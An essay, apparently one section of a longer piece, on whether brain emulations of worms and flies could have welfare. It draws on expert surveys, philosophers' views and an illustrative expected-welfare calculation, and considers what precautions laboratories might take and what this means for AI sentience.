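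The survey also asked whether people would survive having their brains replaced by digital emulations. 28% accepted or leaned towards survival, and 54% chose death. A philosopher could choose death and still think the emulation would be conscious, if they believe that the original person dies and a new conscious being takes their place. Functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness, with 33%. These questions were optional for most respondents, so people interested in the topic may be overrepresented.

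In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about when whole brain emulations might exist. They defined an emulation as a digital copy of a brain's internal causal structure, close enough that nobody could distinguish its behaviour from the original's. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that an emulation of the worm *C. elegans* would exist by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2055. The median date for a 50% chance was 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The survey didn't ask about flies.

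These dates are rough. Respondents chose from a list of years that were mostly a decade apart, and only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference attendees who received the invitation replied. The neuroscientists were predicting what people will be able to build, and they weren't asked whether an emulated worm would feel anything.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) is the survey that comes closest to addressing the copy link. Its 67 participants included researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and forecasters. Their median estimate was an 88% chance that some brain simulations could in principle have subjective experience, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems such as language models.

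We can't infer much about any particular simulation from the 88%, since the claim would be true if even one possible brain simulation had experiences. It is also unclear whether participants were thinking of small animals. The survey's general instructions were to count only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, which would exclude a worm, but this question didn't repeat the restriction.

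Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) provides a partial check, because it surveyed AI researchers more broadly. Their median estimate was a 1% chance that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024, rising to 70% by 2100. The median in Caviola and Saad's sample was 65% by 2100, so their participants were not unusually confident about the long run.

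All of these figures measure opinion. They are a reason not to dismiss the possibility that a simulation could feel, but the people surveyed cannot check whether one does, and many of them rely on the same few arguments.

### Rules for treating an emulated animal

Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) accepts that the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain and suggests judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. Sandberg says we should assume that an emulation may have the same mental properties as the original animal, and treat it accordingly. He was more tentative in comments to Gizmodo, saying that "perhaps it would be best" to make this assumption.

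The rule covers only emulations. Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014) quotes Sandberg's definition, which requires the software to have essentially the same internal causal structure as the original brain when it runs on suitable hardware. A copy that reproduces only behaviour doesn't meet this definition, and neither does Eon's fly.

The demands of Sandberg's rule also depend on how we treat the original animal. British and EU laws on animal experiments cover vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, but not flies or worms. A laboratory that may legally injure any number of flies could do the same to emulated flies and still follow the rule. Someone who thinks laboratories should treat living flies better will want the same for emulated ones.

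Birch would take precautions with a faithful emulation of a fly but not yet with one of a worm, because the evidence of sentience is stronger for living flies than for living worms. In an 80,000 Hours interview, he said that the living animal is more likely to be sentient than its emulation, but that the emulation could still be a candidate for sentience. He didn't say that an emulated fly, if sentient, would feel less than a living one.

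Birch gives emulations this much weight because he takes seriously a view he calls "large-scale computational functionalism". On this view, recreating the general type of computation, such as a global workspace, might be enough for sentience even if the details differ greatly from a brain's.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger goes further and calls for a moratorium on research that "knowingly risks" creating artificial sentience. Birch objects that this wording is either too narrow or too broad. If knowing about a risk requires believing in it, the ban would apply to almost nobody, because few AI researchers believe they are about to create sentience. If carelessness is enough, it might apply to much of the AI industry. Caviola and Saad's participants had mixed views on a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, leaning slightly in favour.

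Seth worries about the opposite mistake, attributing feelings to machines that have none. He argues that this has downsides and that people have only a limited capacity for care. For example, if a charity spends money on simulated flies, it can't spend that money on living animals. Birch partly agrees about priorities. In the same interview, he said that he worries less about brain organoids than about the trillions of animals that are already fairly clear candidates for sentience and that people treat badly.

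Seth's objection is much stronger against some precautions than others. Ending a simulated injury as soon as the experimenter has the data takes almost no effort and diverts no care from anyone. Banning a line of research could prevent a lot of good, especially if the research might have reduced experiments on animals. Birch judges a precaution by whether it is proportionate to the risk, so he can accept Seth's point and still recommend precautions that sacrifice little.

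### Does welfare increase with detail?

In a comment on Vasco Grilo's Effective Altruism Forum post about the review by Becerra and colleagues, a user called huw asked on 6 December 2025 whether an artificial neural network trained to simulate *C. elegans* would have moral significance if the worm does. Grilo replied that the simulation's moral significance would approach the worm's as more of the worm's components were accurately simulated. By moral significance he meant expected welfare per unit of time, counting only pleasant and unpleasant experiences. He thought that matching the worm's behaviour perfectly would not be enough, and that some of the underlying mechanisms might matter too.

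Because Grilo's claim is about *expected* welfare, it could be true on either of two views. On a *gradual* view, a copy with more of the worm's components actually feels more. On a *threshold* view, a copy feels nothing until it includes everything that feeling requires, and then it feels what the worm feels. If there is a threshold and nobody knows where it is, each added component makes it more likely that the copy has passed it.

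The gradual and threshold views still have different consequences. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 connectome copies, each with 30% of a worm's expected welfare. On the gradual view, each copy might feel 30% as much as a worm does. On the threshold view, there might be a 30% chance that all 1,000 feel as much as worms and a 70% chance that none feels anything, because they all share the same design. The expected total welfare is the same on both views, but someone who especially wants to avoid very bad outcomes has more reason to worry if there is a threshold.

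Neither view is clearly more plausible. Chalmers's replacement argument counts against a sharp threshold, but the part meant to rule out gradual fading doesn't work for worms. That makes the gradual view somewhat more plausible for worms than for people, though a single essential mechanism could still create a threshold.

Grilo's claim has two problems on either view. First, the simulation's expected welfare approaches the worm's only if a complete enough simulation is certain to feel whatever the worm feels. Grilo cites Seth in support of including mechanisms, but on Seth's view no amount of detail can guarantee this, so the simulation's expected welfare could level off well below the worm's.

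The other problem is that adding a component can make a copy better or worse off. For example, a copy could suffer more than the worm until modellers added the glia that help a worm get used to repellent smells. Total distress might therefore go up and down as modellers added detail, even if it eventually settled at the worm's level.

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg similarly warns that flawed early scans of people might produce brain-damaged emulations that we would have a duty to look after. An early fly emulation could also be in a bad state that no living fly is in, and comparing it with a healthy fly would not reveal this.

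### A calculation with invented numbers

A more general way to estimate a copy's welfare is to consider several theories at once:

expected welfare of the copy = sum over theories of (probability of the theory × share of welfare that carries over) × expected welfare of the animal

The numbers in this example are invented. Each copy runs on a laptop, and the last three columns give the share of the worm's welfare that carries over if the theory is true.

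| Theory | Probability | Behavioural copy | Connectome copy | Molecular copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right general type of computation is enough | 20% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Computation is enough, but the fine details matter | 10% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| The hardware needs the right physical structure | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only living things can feel | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Overall share** | | **2%** | **17%** | **29%** |

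For the connectome copy, the calculation is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.17. A "share" can mean either the chance that all of the worm's welfare carries over or the part of it that certainly does, so the calculation works for both the threshold and the gradual view.

If there is a 5% chance that worms can feel, and an hour of distress in a worm that can feel counts as −1, then the expected welfare of a living worm during an hour of apparent distress is −0.05. It is −0.001 for the behavioural copy, −0.0085 for the connectome copy and −0.0145 for the molecular copy.

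The probabilities of the theories matter more than the exact shares. Someone sure that only living things can feel will get zero for every copy, while someone sure that the right general type of computation is enough will get 80% for the connectome copy instead of 17%. Hardware can also matter. If a circuit board with a separate circuit for each neuron preserved half of the worm's welfare under the physical-structure theory, a connectome copy on that board would have an overall share of 32%. That is slightly more than a molecular copy on a laptop, even though the board's model would include far less chemistry.

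The formula also wrongly uses the same expected welfare for the worm under every theory, when theories disagree about living worms too. Suppose the chance that a worm feels is only 2% if one of the two computational theories is true, and about 6.3% otherwise. The average is still 5%, but the connectome copy's expected welfare is now 0.17 × −0.02 = −0.0034, less than half the earlier figure. A careful calculation would multiply each theory's probability and share by the worm's expected welfare *under that theory*, then add the results.

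Flies are more likely than worms to feel. If flies have a 50% chance of feeling and the other numbers stay the same, a connectome copy of a distressed fly has an expected welfare of −0.085 per hour, ten times the worm's. But this figure is in hours of fly distress, and nobody knows how an hour of fly distress compares with an hour of worm distress.

Grilo says he is much more uncertain about how much welfare worms would have if sentient than about whether they are sentient. This uncertainty could easily matter more than the type of copy. The molecular copy's share is 14.5 times the behavioural copy's, while reasonable guesses about the intensity of a worm's distress might differ by a factor of a thousand.

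### Faster runs and more copies

A laboratory can run a simulation faster than real time and make as many copies as its computers allow. Suppose it runs 1,000 connectome copies of a distressed worm at 100 times normal speed for one hour. That produces 100,000 hours of simulated distress. At 17% of the expected weight of an hour in a living worm, this is equivalent to 17,000 hours of distress in living worms.

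That total depends on two disputed assumptions. The first is that welfare depends on simulated time, so a copy running at 100 times normal speed has 100 hours of distress in one hour on the laboratory's clock. Caviola and Saad report the alternative view that welfare depends on objective duration, which is the time on that clock. The second is that identical runs count separately.

| | Every run counts | Identical runs count once |
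|---|---|---|
| Welfare depends on simulated time | 17,000 worm-hours | 17 worm-hours |
| Welfare depends on clock time | 170 worm-hours | 0.17 worm-hours |

Simulated time is the better choice in this example because the whole 17% comes from theories on which computation is enough for feeling, and a computation stays the same however fast a computer runs it. Someone who thinks clock time matters because feeling depends on physical processes should probably also give the laptop copy a lower share.

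The dispute about identical runs is harder. On one view, two computers that go through exactly the same states produce only one experience, which occurs in two places. Oddly, this would mean that a laboratory could start a second run of a suffering worm without adding any suffering, as long as the first was still going. Whether a run did any harm could even depend on whether a computer in another country was already running the same simulation.

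Counting every run separately is not always straightforward either. Some computers perform each calculation twice to catch errors. It isn't obvious whether such a computer would contain one simulated worm or two, or how many it would contain if it repeated only half of the calculations. Caviola and Saad looked for a suitable criterion for counting digital minds but could not find one, so their survey does not include one.

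I would count separate runs on separate computers separately, because two living worms in identical states would surely count as two.

The dispute over identical runs affects few experiments in practice, because repeating a run exactly gives a researcher no new data. Laboratories usually vary the conditions or add random noise, so the runs differ.

### What this means for a laboratory

For the models that exist today, these considerations support only precautions that take very little money or effort. Most of the models have no hunger, lasting moods or learning, and their share of an animal's welfare is probably well below the 17% in the example. A laboratory could record which models include harm signals or learning from punishment, so that someone notices when a more complete model needs more care.

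Simulated injury would be the most worrying experiment on a better copy. To reproduce the lasting hypersensitivity of flies that have lost a leg, a researcher would have to simulate weeks of possible pain. The researcher could use fewer runs and end each one as soon as the measurement was complete. Cutting 10,000 runs from an hour to six minutes each would remove 90% of the simulated time. In experiments that don't study harm, the researcher could also switch off the neurons that detect it. This would work a little like a local anaesthetic, though it might not remove every source of distress.

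Pausing a simulation is different from restraining an animal, because nothing happens in the simulation between steps. If the simulated animal feels anything, it presumably doesn't experience the pause. But if researchers save the simulation while the animal is in distress, that distress may resume each time someone restarts it. If many laboratories use such a file as a starting point, it could cause far more suffering than the original experiment.

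Deletion is harder to judge. If only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, deleting a copy is bad when it prevents good experiences and good when it prevents bad ones. Sandberg told Live Science that it might be wrong to switch off a damaged human emulation, and that it is unclear whether researchers could store one while trying to make a better version. Those worries are weaker for a worm or fly, which probably has no plans that deletion would frustrate. If a copy seems to be in constant distress and nobody can fix it, stopping it is better than letting it run, and keeping the file lets researchers restart it later.

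Emulations might also spare living animals from experiments, and Birch told 80,000 Hours that outlawing brain emulation would be a mistake for this reason. Much brain research involves injuring animals' brains or altering their genes, and researchers could make far more precise changes to a working emulation. He thinks it would be inconsistent to stop emulation research for fear of creating sentience while continuing to experiment on animals that are clearly sentient.

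His argument is convincing only if researchers limit the number of runs. If each simulated fly counts for 17% as much as a living one, replacing 1,000 distressed flies reduces expected suffering only while there are fewer than about 5,900 equally distressed copies (1,000/0.17), each running for the same simulated time. Extra runs cost little, so a laboratory could easily exceed that number. A copy accurate enough to replace a fly in pain research is also more likely to include whatever makes pain feel bad, and researchers must first compare it with living flies to check its accuracy.

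A review board could weigh the possible harms and benefits of emulating an animal. British regulators already require a harm-benefit analysis for experiments on protected animals, to judge whether the likely benefits justify the harm. Birch would like boards to consider research on brain organoids alongside animal research, asking whether organoids could replace more animals and whether the work on them is going too far. The same boards could ask both questions about emulations.

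Leaving such decisions to individual researchers would be risky because anyone with the file can run the emulation. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that the vulnerability of conscious emulations is more a problem of institutional design than of individual ethics. For example, a careful laboratory might run a fly emulation for only a few minutes at a time and then publish the code. A hobbyist could then leave the emulation running in a game that punishes it. A board that reviewed the experiment but not the release would miss most of the risk.

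### AI systems that copy no animal

In the same forum exchange about the review by Becerra and colleagues, huw asked whether the image-recognition networks on a phone, or large language models, would also matter if a simulated worm did. huw also asked whether we are "already torturing billions of digital minds".

The case for giving a simulated worm moral weight is that we have some evidence that real worms feel, and the simulation copies some of what might make them feel. A network that labels photographs doesn't copy an animal, so the calculation for the worm can't be applied to it. This is true even if the network has more artificial neurons than the worm's 302 real ones, because the argument doesn't rest on the number of neurons.

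If someone somehow showed that a worm simulation on a laptop felt discomfort, that would prove that ordinary computers can support feeling. It would remove one of the main reasons for doubting that any AI system could feel, but researchers would still need evidence that a particular AI system performs the right computations.

The implications of a negative result for AI would depend on its cause. If the simulated worm felt nothing because only living things can feel, no AI system on ordinary hardware would feel anything either. If it felt nothing because the model left out neuropeptides that perform an essential computation, a different AI system might perform that computation in another way. And if living worms don't feel anything, we would learn almost nothing about AI from a copy that doesn't either.

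Grilo answered huw's question by comparing costs. He assumed that a computer produces as much welfare per arithmetic operation as a healthy human brain. On that assumption, he calculated that computing would have to become more than 500 million times cheaper before improving digital welfare was a better use of money than helping soil animals. If prices kept falling as fast as they did between 2006 and 2023, this would take about 61 years.

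This assumption is hard to reconcile with what he said about the simulated worm. A molecular copy needs vastly more operations per simulated second than a connectome copy. If welfare depended on the number of operations, the molecular copy's welfare could rise far above the worm's instead of approaching it. Counting operations also leaves out what the computer is calculating, so a weather forecast would have as much welfare as an emulated brain that used the same number of operations.

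Sentience in language models has to be judged on separate evidence, and what they say is poor evidence because they learned from what people write about feelings. Birch doesn't think this settles the matter. He told 80,000 Hours it has become more credible that a model might portray a helpful human so well because it has some of the same cognitive and emotional processes, but he had not concluded that any model was a sentience candidate.

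Caviola and Saad's participants thought brain simulations were more likely than machine-learning systems to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital mind to be a machine-learning system. Their median probability for this was 50%, compared with 15% for a brain simulation. One reason they gave was that companies are investing far more in machine learning. Rules written only for copies of animals would not cover the systems these participants thought most likely to feel first.
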